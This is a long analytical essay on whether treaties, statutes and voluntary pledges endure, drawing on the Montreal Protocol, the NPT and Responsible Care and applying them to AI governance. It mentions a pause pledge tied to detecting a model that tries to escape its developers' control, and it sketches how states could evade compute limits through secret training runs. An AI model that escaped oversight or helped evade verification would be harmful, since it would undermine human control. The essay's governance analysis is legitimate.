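Leaving may also damage a country's reputation. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that other governments and market analysts trust a country less after it leaves an organisation. Helfer thinks the damage is often small if a country rarely leaves treaties and follows the exit procedure when it does, because it has openly obeyed the rules. An exit clause therefore slows withdrawal but also makes it more respectable. A powerful country can also withstand some loss of trust,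 because others will need to deal with it anyway.

The last obstacle is that if one party stops complying, the others may stop too. This is a strong deterrent when each party cares mainly about what its rivals do, as with missiles. It is weaker when a country can leave and keep most of the benefits. For example, a country that leaves a climate treaty still gains from everyone else's emission cuts.

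If a country follows a treaty's exit clause, the treaty normally gives the remaining members no right to punish it for leaving. They can still use other means, such as trade sanctions, but each would prefer that another member do it. Helfer gives the example of an American law that allowed sanctions against countries that ignored the international whaling rules, including those that had left the whaling convention. By 2005 the United States had never imposed these sanctions, because they would have hurt American interests and its relations with Japan and Russia mattered more.

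### How often states leave and organisations die

Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost any members. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the war.

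Some of these exits were routine, such as dropping an outdated labour convention or replacing it with a newer one. North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty counts the same as any of these. The count leaves out threats to withdraw and countries that stay in a treaty but ignore it.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. Countries later returned in about half the cases, and by some calculations they never carried out about 90% of their threats to leave. Countries were more likely to withdraw when their preferences had moved away from those of other members or their power was declining. Nationalism and populism had no consistent effect. The researchers' earlier data, on about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, also pointed to diverging preferences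 rather than nationalism.

Countries were also no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, which is encouraging for anyone designing a strict treaty. But countries that dislike tough enforcement may never join. A powerful country's departure can also lead others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017.

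Organisations disappear more often than these withdrawals might suggest. Of 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) no longer existed in 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and 22% of them ended within a decade of founding. Organisations ended most often around the two world wars. Other organisations replaced or absorbed 101 of the 218, so cooperation didn't always end. Organisations with more members were less likely to end, but successful organisations also attract members, so it's hard to tell which caused which. Large and important organisations are safer, but *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 that have ended since 1815.

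However, an organisation may survive yet achieve little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) classified international economic organisations from 1950 onwards by what they did. About 52% were alive, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their goals. Around 10% were dead. Nearly 38% were "zombies", which kept an office open and stayed somewhat active but achieved very little. Gray found that organisations did better if they could attract talented staff and had some freedom to make policy.

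Organisations can also move between these conditions. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic body founded in 1988, stopped holding full meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president. It didn't hold another for 18 years, but a dataset that records only whether a body exists would list it as surviving throughout.

None of these counts includes company pledges, so they can't show that treaties last longer than voluntary commitments.

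### Responsible Care

The best-known evidence on voluntary industry programmes comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the industry feared that the disaster would lead to much stricter regulation. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to commit to ten principles and, over the next few years, to six codes covering topics such as pollution prevention and emergency planning.

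Under Responsible Care, members assessed their own progress. In the early years, the association did not require outside audits, publish individual companies' results or expel companies for doing badly. The program had fairly detailed content but no real verification or penalties.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that companies must report under federal law, weighted them by how harmful each chemical was, and adjusted for the size and type of plant. Members polluted more than non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly after the programme started. Emissions were falling across the industry, so members could truthfully report progress that the programme had not caused.

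King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. A company could benefit from the programme's good reputation without spending much on cleaner production, and dirtier companies had more to gain from that reputation.

Members differed from non-members in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and found that plants in the programme polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside it. But in a companion study they estimated that the programme had cut industrial accidents by almost 70%, possibly because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may keep a voluntary promise fairly well when they would suffer from breaking it.

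Studies of other programmes support the idea that checks and penalties matter. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes. The forestry industry's programme, which expelled companies that broke its rules, attracted cleaner companies, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that plants certified under ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard with outside audits, reduced their emissions more than uncertified plants did. The chemical association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

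### The case for voluntary commitments

A treaty can arrive too late. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it took another four years to enter into force. In 2023 the White House got its first voluntary AI commitments from seven companies within months. An AI treaty that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention would apply to systems very different from those its negotiators had in mind.

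Promises can also be more ambitious when nobody can enforce them. In 1987 ministers from the countries around the North Sea pledged to halve the amount of dangerous substances reaching it through rivers by 1995. Some governments would have disputed every word of a binding text. Negotiators can get part of this advantage by making a treaty easy to leave. Helfer argues that an exit clause can persuade more states to join and to accept deeper commitments, though it also gives their partners less reason to rely on them.

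Voluntary rules sometimes lead to binding ones. In the 1980s UN agencies drew up voluntary procedures for telling poorer countries about dangerous chemicals and letting them refuse imports. Governments tried these out for most of a decade before turning them into the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. California's requirement that AI developers publish safety frameworks also began as a voluntary practice. But companies may also offer a pledge to persuade legislators that no law is needed, and it's hard to tell in advance whether a pledge will lead to a law or prevent one.

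A more basic objection is that treaties may get credit for behaviour they didn't cause. Scholars had noticed that states mostly obey treaties even when nobody punishes violations. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states often sign only treaties that require what they would do anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If the depth is close to zero, perfect compliance is easy and is little evidence that the treaty changed their behaviour.

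Deeper treaties need stronger penalties, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a shallow agreement is worth 10 a year to each of two countries, and one of them could gain 8 by cheating before the other noticed. If the other would then stop cooperating for a year, the cheater would lose 10, more than it gained. Now suppose a deeper agreement is worth 25 a year to each country, but cheating would bring in 60. The other country would have to stop cooperating for three years to make the cheater lose more than it gained, a loss of 75. The country imposing the penalty would also lose 75, so its threat is less believable.

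Research on the International Monetary Fund shows how hard it is to tell whether a treaty changes behaviour. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted a legal duty not to restrict certain foreign payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the evidence and concluded that most of the difference came from which governments signed. Helfer acknowledges the same problem with the low exit rate he reports, since governments have no need to leave a treaty that requires nothing new of them.

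This is a good argument against judging treaties by compliance or length of membership, but a weaker one for voluntary pledges. If states won't keep a demanding promise without a penalty for breaking it, there is little reason to expect companies to, especially when their competitors have promised nothing. Treaties can also start shallow and deepen, as the Montreal Protocol did. Downs and his colleagues concluded that deep cooperation needs more enforcement, which most voluntary commitments lack.

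### One pause pledge in three forms

Suppose an American developer promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP until independent testers confirm that the developer can detect and stop a model that tries to escape its control. The same words could appear in a company policy, an American statute or a treaty.

If the pledge is only company policy, the board can drop it in an afternoon. The company might have to explain the change under California law, and it would face bad publicity and perhaps some resignations. But keeping the pledge puts the company further behind its competitors every month. If their training compute grows fourfold a year, a company that stands still will have half as much as they do after six months and a quarter as much after a year. The consequences of breaking the pledge don't grow in the same way, so a board that kept it in the spring might drop it in the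 autumn, even if it is just as sincere as before.

A statute would bind every developer in the country, which would remove the pressure from domestic competitors. Repealing it would require a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. Repeal could take years, or a few weeks if it were added to a bill Congress had to pass anyway.

A president who disliked the law could also decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese owner of TikTok, a video app, to sell it or see it banned in the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. On his first day in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he later extended the delay several times. A developer that relied on such an order would risk prosecution by a later government, but by then the model would already exist. The American pause would also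 never have bound Chinese developers.

Suppose the United States and China put the pause into a treaty that required a year's notice to withdraw. An American president could probably withdraw without asking Congress, so the treaty might be easier to end than a statute. But unlike repealing a statute, withdrawing would also free China to train larger models. A president who wanted to stay ahead would have to consider whether the United States would keep its lead once both countries resumed competing.

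| Form | Who can end it | Fastest way out | Main cost of ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The board | The same day | Bad publicity, lost staff |
| American statute | Congress and the president | Weeks to years for repeal; a day for the president to stop enforcing it | Votes in Congress; legal risk for companies if the law is still in force |
| Treaty with China | The president, probably alone | One year | China may resume training too |

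The year's notice would protect each country less than it seems to, because both could spend the year buying chips and building data centres without breaking the treaty, then start training the day the notice period ended. A shorter notice period would also make cheating easier. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 14 weeks on 300,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of their top speed. With the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, a government could secretly start such a run on the day it gave notice and be nearly finished when the treaty stopped binding it.

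Congress could also put the limit in a statute, so that a president who left the treaty would still have to get the law repealed or ignore it. But neither the treaty nor the statute would last long if Americans came to believe that China was secretly training above the limit. They would think the United States was giving up larger models and getting nothing in return, and without inspectors China couldn't disprove the suspicion even if it were false.

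## Who defends a rule once it exists

A statute or treaty can slow down a government that wants to end a rule, but it can't make anyone defend the rule. A rule's defending constituency consists of the groups that would lose something from its repeal and can act to prevent it. Some wanted the rule from the start. Others, such as inspectors and companies that have already paid to comply, have a stake in it only because it exists.

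The Montreal Protocol gained many supporters after it took effect, including chemical companies that had fought earlier limits. AI governance measures have gained some supporters too, but most are small organisations, and the opponents of these measures include some of the world's richest companies and investors.

### How a policy creates supporters

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) brought together research on how policies change political groups. Political scientists had previously explained policies mainly by asking which groups had pushed for them. After Congress made pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War more generous, for example, the veterans organised to demand more. In Sweden, the government let trade unions run unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join and made the unions stronger.

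Policies also change what people expect and how they plan. The American Social Security system uses today's workers' contributions to pay today's pensioners. If the government switched to individual retirement savings, workers would have to keep paying for current pensioners while also saving for themselves. Pierson argues that this made large-scale privatisation unthinkable under Ronald Reagan. Britain's earnings-related pension scheme was much less developed, so Margaret Thatcher's government could move people towards private pensions.

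Pierson calls this "lock-in" and borrows four conditions for it from research on technology. A policy is harder to reverse if it cost a lot to set up, if people have learned to work with it, if each person benefits from doing what others do, and if people expect it to last. Expectations can be self-fulfilling. A company that expects a rule to last will build a factory that depends on it, and then has a reason to defend the rule.

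A policy can also lead its opponents to organise. In the early 1970s Congress passed environmental and safety laws that applied to many industries at once. Executives who had rarely worked together found they had common interests and formed or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable. Pierson admitted that most of the research consisted of examples and that nobody knew how common these effects were.

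### Airlines and taxes

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them. He argues that the reforms that last destroy the existing "policy subsystem", the settled network of agencies, committees and interest groups around an issue.

His best example is airline deregulation. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then let airlines decide for themselves and set a date for closing the board. By the time the board closed at the end of 1984, new airlines had entered the market and older ones had rebuilt their networks around large hubs. An airline that wanted its old protection back had no board to lobby, and its competitors would have fought any attempt to restore it.

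The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28% and removed many tax breaks. Economists admired it, but its benefits were spread over millions of taxpayers, while the losers were well organised. The reform also left Congress's procedures for passing tax bills unchanged, so lobbyists could ask the same committees for new breaks. According to *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the law passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president. Later changes eroded the reform but, as Mehrotra and Bayer stress, didn't completely overturn it.

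A 1990s reform of government purchasing had mixed results. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) reports that the reform abolished a forum where technology companies could challenge contract awards and won support from new suppliers. But the old interest groups survived, and Patashnik regretted that the reform hadn't put the lawyers who handled these challenges out of business. Members of Congress also continued to gain more from exposing scandals than from letting officials take risks.

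Airline deregulation is an awkward model for AI governance because it removed rules, while most AI governance measures add them. New airlines existed because of the reform and defended it by competing. A new AI company is more likely to see added rules as an obstacle.

### Why support often fails to appear

A policy may give its supporters too little to fight for. In the 1960s the Model Cities programme was supposed to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors spread the same money over 227 congressional districts. No district got enough for people there to care much, and a few years later the government merged the programme into another one. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* also lists delayed benefits, narrow votes and opponents who keep their institutions among the reasons support fails to develop.

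Even people who gain from a policy may turn against it. In 1988 Congress gave pensioners cover for prescription drugs and charged the richest up to $800 extra a year. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the full $800. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

New policies are therefore vulnerable. In Grossmann's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, Patashnik cites research finding that an American federal programme has a 1% chance of termination in each of its first ten years, and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing substantially. Over the decade, that is roughly a 10% chance of ending and a 34% to 40% chance of ending or changing substantially. Another study he cites found that an American law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years after the president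 signs it. These figures are only a rough guide to a company policy or a European regulation, but if AI governance measures follow the same pattern, most of their riskiest years are still ahead.

Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), is about policies that provoke a backlash. Opponents need a motive, usually a large, visible loss, as well as money or organisation and somewhere to take their complaint. The United States offers many such places, including Congress, courts and state governments. SoRelle (2025) praises the theory in a review of the book but thinks its definition of backlash may be too broad, since groups that stand to lose money nearly always lobby. By her narrower definition, which requires a threat to a group's status, Nvidia's campaign against chip controls would be ordinary interest-group politics, though it can still end a rule.

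### DuPont changes sides

In 1975, a year after scientists first warned about CFCs, DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It then spent a decade arguing that the evidence wasn't good enough. In 1980 it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against further American limits. It also cut back its research on substitutes once new rules looked unlikely.

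In September 1986 the Alliance and DuPont both came out in favour of international limits on the growth of CFCs. But on 4 March 1988, after governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science still didn't justify a drastic cut. Eleven days later a panel of leading researchers reported that ozone had fallen over populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well as over the Antarctic. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

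The timing suggests that the science mattered in 1988. The science explains less about 1986, when researchers still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic hole. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, because a company that kept selling CFCs after such a report might have been sued by people with skin cancer. This is plausible but hard to prove from DuPont's public statements.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe put more weight on profit in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and many companies could make them. Substitutes were harder to make and would cost several times as much, so customers wouldn't buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont had the research staff to get ahead of its competitors. The International Science Council also mentions this business opportunity, along with public alarm about CFCs and the threat of trade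 penalties.

In 1986 DuPont had no substitute ready for most uses and thought development would take about five years, so the story sometimes told, that it had a substitute ready and then asked for a ban, exaggerates the role of profit. DuPont most likely accepted limits at first because it expected them anyway and preferred one international rule to a stricter American one. The 1988 report then made its position very hard to defend, and the prospect of selling substitutes reduced the financial cost of giving in.

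Whatever its motive, DuPont then invested hundreds of millions of dollars in substitutes, and any factory still selling cheap CFCs threatened that investment. But some of the money went into HCFCs, the less damaging replacements. The industry wanted many years of HCFC sales to earn back its costs, so the same companies that defended the CFC ban resisted an early end to HCFCs.

### An office with a reason to comply

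The Multilateral Fund created supporters inside governments by paying for small national ozone offices in more than 140 developing countries. *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003) draws on interviews with officials to describe how this worked in China.

Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the protocol. The chemical ministry feared that new factories would have to close, and the planning commission thought China lacked the money and technology. The ministry for light industry wanted to join because China couldn't otherwise export CFC refrigerators to member countries. Once the fund existed, several ministries wanted to run the programme. The National Environmental Protection Agency, which was relatively weak, got the job and used it to prove itself. When the government upgraded the agency to a full ministry in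 1998, it also gained powers over other environmental treaties from the foreign ministry.

Within the agency, a project office set up in 1992 handled the fund's grants. Its staff got equipment, training, foreign travel and influence over who received money. By 1999 it had more than 40 employees, half of them temporary, while the whole ministry had about 200. The office had so much work that applications slowed down, but it was reluctant to give any of it to other agencies.

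This self-interest helped the protocol, because China would lose the grants if it didn't meet the fund's requirements. But it also caused problems. In 1996 China's production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94% above its own voluntary target. Industrial ministries had a reason to exaggerate how much their factories used, since higher figures could bring in more money. Until 1997 the agency kept local environmental bureaus out of the programme, and some bureaus believed it did so to control the funds. Those bureaus normally enforced environmental rules, so without them hardly anyone enforced the protocol's.

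More than 1,000 small foam manufacturers received no money in those years, and many had never heard of the fund or the CFC limits. Investigators found illegal CFC-11 in the same industry in 2018. The findings are two decades apart, so the lack of funding didn't necessarily lead to the illegal use. Still, companies that had never received anything from the protocol had little reason to support it.

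The environmental agency didn't always get its way either. It wanted China to ratify the 1992 amendment, but the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly objected because farmers relied on the pesticide methyl bromide. China hadn't ratified the amendment when Zhao and Ortolano wrote their paper.

### The AIM Act and its supporters

In the United States, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 requires the same HFC cuts as the Kigali Amendment. Its main Senate sponsors were John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, and both states had companies that made replacements for HFCs. The Alliance that DuPont had helped found to resist CFC limits, since renamed, lobbied for the law, as did makers of air conditioners and refrigeration equipment. An industry study had predicted that joining Kigali would add 33,000 American manufacturing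 jobs by 2027.

This support got its first serious test in October 2025, when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed looser rules on where companies could use HFCs. The equipment makers' association, many of whose members had already redesigned their products, objected that the change would raise prices by keeping demand high while the law continued to cut supply. Supermarkets, which have to pay for new refrigeration systems, welcomed the proposal.

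The coalition therefore held among companies that sell the new technology, but less well among those that buy it. Its members also showed little ability, or perhaps little desire, to protect American payments to the Multilateral Fund, which Congress cut off in 2025. American manufacturers benefit directly from rules that make customers replace old equipment, but much less directly from money that helps a foreign factory comply.

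### Who wants the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last

States that gave up nuclear weapons, or the chance to build them, have a strong interest in making sure their rivals do the same. Argentina and Brazil both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1980s. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other, and both later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Brazil left, Argentina would lose much of what it had gained by giving up its own programme.

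But such states don't always want a stronger treaty. Brazil still refuses the Additional Protocol, arguing that countries without nuclear weapons have already accepted enough restrictions while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded despite having given one of them. Ukraine's experience may also discourage other states from giving up weapons.

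The International Atomic Energy Agency has about 2,500 staff, who have professional and personal reasons to defend inspections. It also helps poorer countries with cancer treatment, crops and water supplies, so governments without nuclear power stations still have a reason to support it. Unlike China's ozone office, though, the agency predates the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would probably survive without it.

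Nuclear exporters gain when the same conditions apply to all of them. If a Canadian company insists on inspections and loses a reactor order to a French company that doesn't, Canada has a reason to drop its conditions unless France accepts them too. But exporters also want large customers, so they had good reason to support an exception for India as well as the rule itself. After governments exempted India from the usual rule in 2008, American, French and Russian companies all hoped to sell it reactors.

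### Who gains from the AI levers

| Lever | Who gains if it survives | Who gains if it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Regulators' technical staff, outside evaluators, large developers that already comply | Developers close to the threshold, late entrants, their investors |
| Chip export controls | Security agencies, critics of China in Congress, American companies competing for chips, Huawei | Nvidia and AMD, Chinese developers, foreign data centres that serve them |
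| Safety frameworks and audit laws | Safety staff, evaluators, auditors, developers that already bear the costs | Developers trying to catch up, investors who want faster releases |
| Safety institutes | Their staff, security agencies, developers that use their findings | Developers with embarrassing test results, rival agencies |

Compute thresholds have the weakest support of the four. Nobody's income depends on the number 10²⁵, and a regulator could keep most of its staff if the law selected models in some other way. The revenue tests in the California and New York laws may help those laws last, because they give fewer small companies a reason to complain.

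Chip controls have stronger defenders. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November 2026 rule, and several members of Congress have built reputations on the issue. Some American companies also gain, because chips that can't go to China may be available to them. In 2025 Microsoft publicly supported the failed measure to give American customers first claim on AI chips, and Amazon reportedly supported it in private.

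Nvidia's losses are large and easy to see. Its $4.5 billion charge over the H20 chip would have funded the British safety institute for roughly fifty years. Huawei benefits from the ban on its competitor's chips but can hardly lobby Congress to keep it. The government's 25% share of H200 sales could also create support for selling more. If the money started arriving, officials who stopped the sales would give up that revenue.

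By Pierson's conditions, the controls are unlikely to become locked in at home, because American companies can't plan around a rule that changes almost every year. Chinese companies, however, could plan on losing access at some point, so they have invested in domestic chips. Those investments are hard to reverse, but they make the controls less effective.

Audit laws could create a more dependable constituency. Illinois's SB 315 creates paid work for auditors, who would then want other states to copy it. But the business may stay small. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year, the industry would earn $30 million, less than some technology investors spend on a single election campaign. Auditors who depend on developers for income might also prefer easy audits to strict ones.

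The American safety institute has the same problem as Model Cities. It has had about $10 million a year to cover a fast-growing field, and few people outside the institute would notice if that money disappeared. Developers value good testing, but they can get it from the British institute or private evaluators. Security agencies also value testing, but they may prefer to do it themselves, as Trump's June 2026 order partly allows.

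### Campaign money, state governments and voters

Opponents of state AI laws organised quickly. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, began in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It reported raising $125 million that year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

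The donors don't all want the same thing, and most say they want some federal rules. Their main demand is federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws. A company can reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty. The dispute is over whether Congress would replace the state laws with comparable rules or simply remove them.

State governments have been the most effective defenders so far. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a version of it. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Obernolte's 2026 draft would bar some of these laws for three years. State officials are defending their own power as well as AI safety, so they will probably keep resisting even if they lose interest in AI. Patashnik similarly argues that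 Medicaid, the American health programme for poorer people, survives partly because governors, hospitals and insurers have a stake in it.

Voters also favour rules. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But Patashnik gives polls little weight in predicting whether a law will last, because most people don't follow the details, while interest groups do. Legislators may fear angering voters by repealing a whole law, but few voters will notice if a committee changes the definition of a "large developer".

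AI companies' employees notice such details. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading developers urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, which several of their employers opposed, but he vetoed it. Staff can also threaten to leave, and because they are hard to replace, their departure could hurt a company more than a fine. But many own shares that would gain value from faster growth, so their interests are divided too.

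### Are large developers trying to burden their rivals?

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to benefit themselves. A large company might support a rule it dislikes because the rule hurts its competitors more. A law that costs $5 million a year to comply with would take 0.01% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion, but half of revenue from one earning $10 million.

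If companies defended rules mainly to hold back smaller rivals, the largest should have supported the early state bills and newcomers should have opposed them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic gave it only qualified support, after the sponsor had weakened it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was barely a year old and trying to catch up, supported it. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 the following year, but because of that law's revenue test, it would do little to hold back start-ups, though it could slow down a company whose revenue had just passed $500 million.

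The suspicion that AI companies support rules because they hurt rivals is more convincing when the rivals are foreign. Anthropic has long argued for strict chip controls, which handicap its Chinese competitors and do it little harm. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the US government to consider restricting Chinese models, after DeepSeek had become a serious competitor. Both companies also gave security reasons, which may well be sincere, but the restrictions they argued for also serve their own interests.

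Developers that have already slowed down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, have a further reason to want binding rules, because their rivals would then have to slow down too. DuPont was in a similar position in 1986. A selfish motive doesn't make a rule bad, but it does mean legislators should expect these companies to favour the version they already follow.

DuPont also had a new product to sell once the old one was illegal. An AI developer would have a similar advantage if governments kept models with weak safeguards off the market, since customers would have to buy from companies with stronger safeguards. Anthropic hasn't gained that kind of advantage from supporting regulation so far. It made both of the models that the American government forced off the public market in June 2026.

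## Which treaty features could work for AI

The Montreal Protocol gave DuPont a market for substitutes and China's ozone office a supply of grants, so both had reasons to defend it. An AI treaty would start with few supporters of this kind and would depend more on its design. Five features of the Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty look worth copying, if they can be built for AI. Even a faithful copy might fail, because seven treaties were too few to show which features make an agreement last.

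### Tightening the rules without a new treaty

The AI equivalent would be an agreement with a fixed procedure and changeable numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty meant to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people. Its drafters expect a real agreement to leave many details to other documents, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

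The EU has had a procedure like this since 2024, but the Commission hasn't used it to change the 10²⁵ threshold, partly because people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Every major adjustment to the Montreal Protocol's CFC limits reduced CFC use, and governments argued mainly about how fast. Companies near the EU threshold want it raised, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

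*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using broad capability tests to set the compute threshold. If a score that once took 10²⁵ FLOP now takes 5 × 10²⁴, regulators could halve the threshold. They would still have to agree on the tests, and the lower threshold would cover more small companies.

An AI treaty would also need a way to loosen its limits, because members would want more powerful AI once they could build it safely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at older nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. It recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. However, developers who expected the limits to end would spend the term preparing to expand.

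Members could also leave in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty buying enough chips to match the members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once could resume training in time to stay ahead. But a government could also cheat by secretly starting a 14-week training run on the day it gave notice. It would finish about three weeks before the treaty stopped binding it.

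### A number that tracks the harm

The Montreal Protocol counts tonnes of each chemical, weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Nuclear inspectors count kilograms of uranium and plutonium. Chemistry and physics keep both measures fairly stable. For example, a tonne of CFC-11 does about as much damage now as it did in 1987.

The nearest AI equivalent is training compute, but its link to a model's ability weakens as algorithms improve. Perplexity tracks ability more closely but misses much of what developers add after pre-training. Neither measures harm, which also depends on who uses a model and what safeguards it has.

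A crude threshold does less damage when it selects models for closer scrutiny, as the European one does, than when it bans them. A treaty that banned training above the same threshold would prohibit harmless models that crossed it and allow dangerous ones just below it.

Governments also have to trust the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the European, American and British approaches all relied on what developers reported about their own training. The Montreal Protocol relies on self-reporting too, but scientists detected the illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air. No comparable method can detect how many operations were used to train a finished model.

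### Inspecting chips and data centres

Chips are the best candidate for a scarce physical input. Ansari gives three reasons: large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the amount of computation can in principle be counted.

Some checks would work today. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who used which chips and for how long. Software can also detect AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. Suppose inspectors ran it on 1,000 large computing jobs, of which 20 were training runs, and it misclassified 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would find 19 of the 20 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Inspectors could follow up all 68 cases, but nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

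The checks that a treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. In one design, engineers would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, so they would fit easily, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If they started now, the meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. By then chip-making may have spread beyond a few friendly countries, which would leave the United States and its allies with less power to require the meters.

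Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how an international body could supervise such chips. It would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, watch production, and thoroughly test about one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 altered chips, it would be over 99%. This testing would protect well against a large secret training run. But Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and random testing would catch a single device only 0.1% of the time, so they want several other layers of checks.

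Ansari thinks the aim should be to make tampering visible, because nobody can make a tamper-proof chip. Nuclear inspectors' seals work the same way. Anyone can break one, but the next inspector will see that it is broken.

### Benefits for members and costs for outsiders

An AI version would offer chips, models or help using them to countries that accepted limits, and less to those that refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes two such proposals. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", members would regulate their own most advanced developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly keep chips from countries that stayed out. The "NPT+" proposed by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, set rules on its use and give other countries a share of the benefits.

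American chip controls already put outsiders at a disadvantage, but there is no agreement for those outsiders to join. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule favoured some countries mainly because they were close American allies. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could avoid the trade bans by joining or by showing that it met the same limits. China cannot escape the chip controls by limiting its own AI development, so the controls give it no reason to accept such limits.

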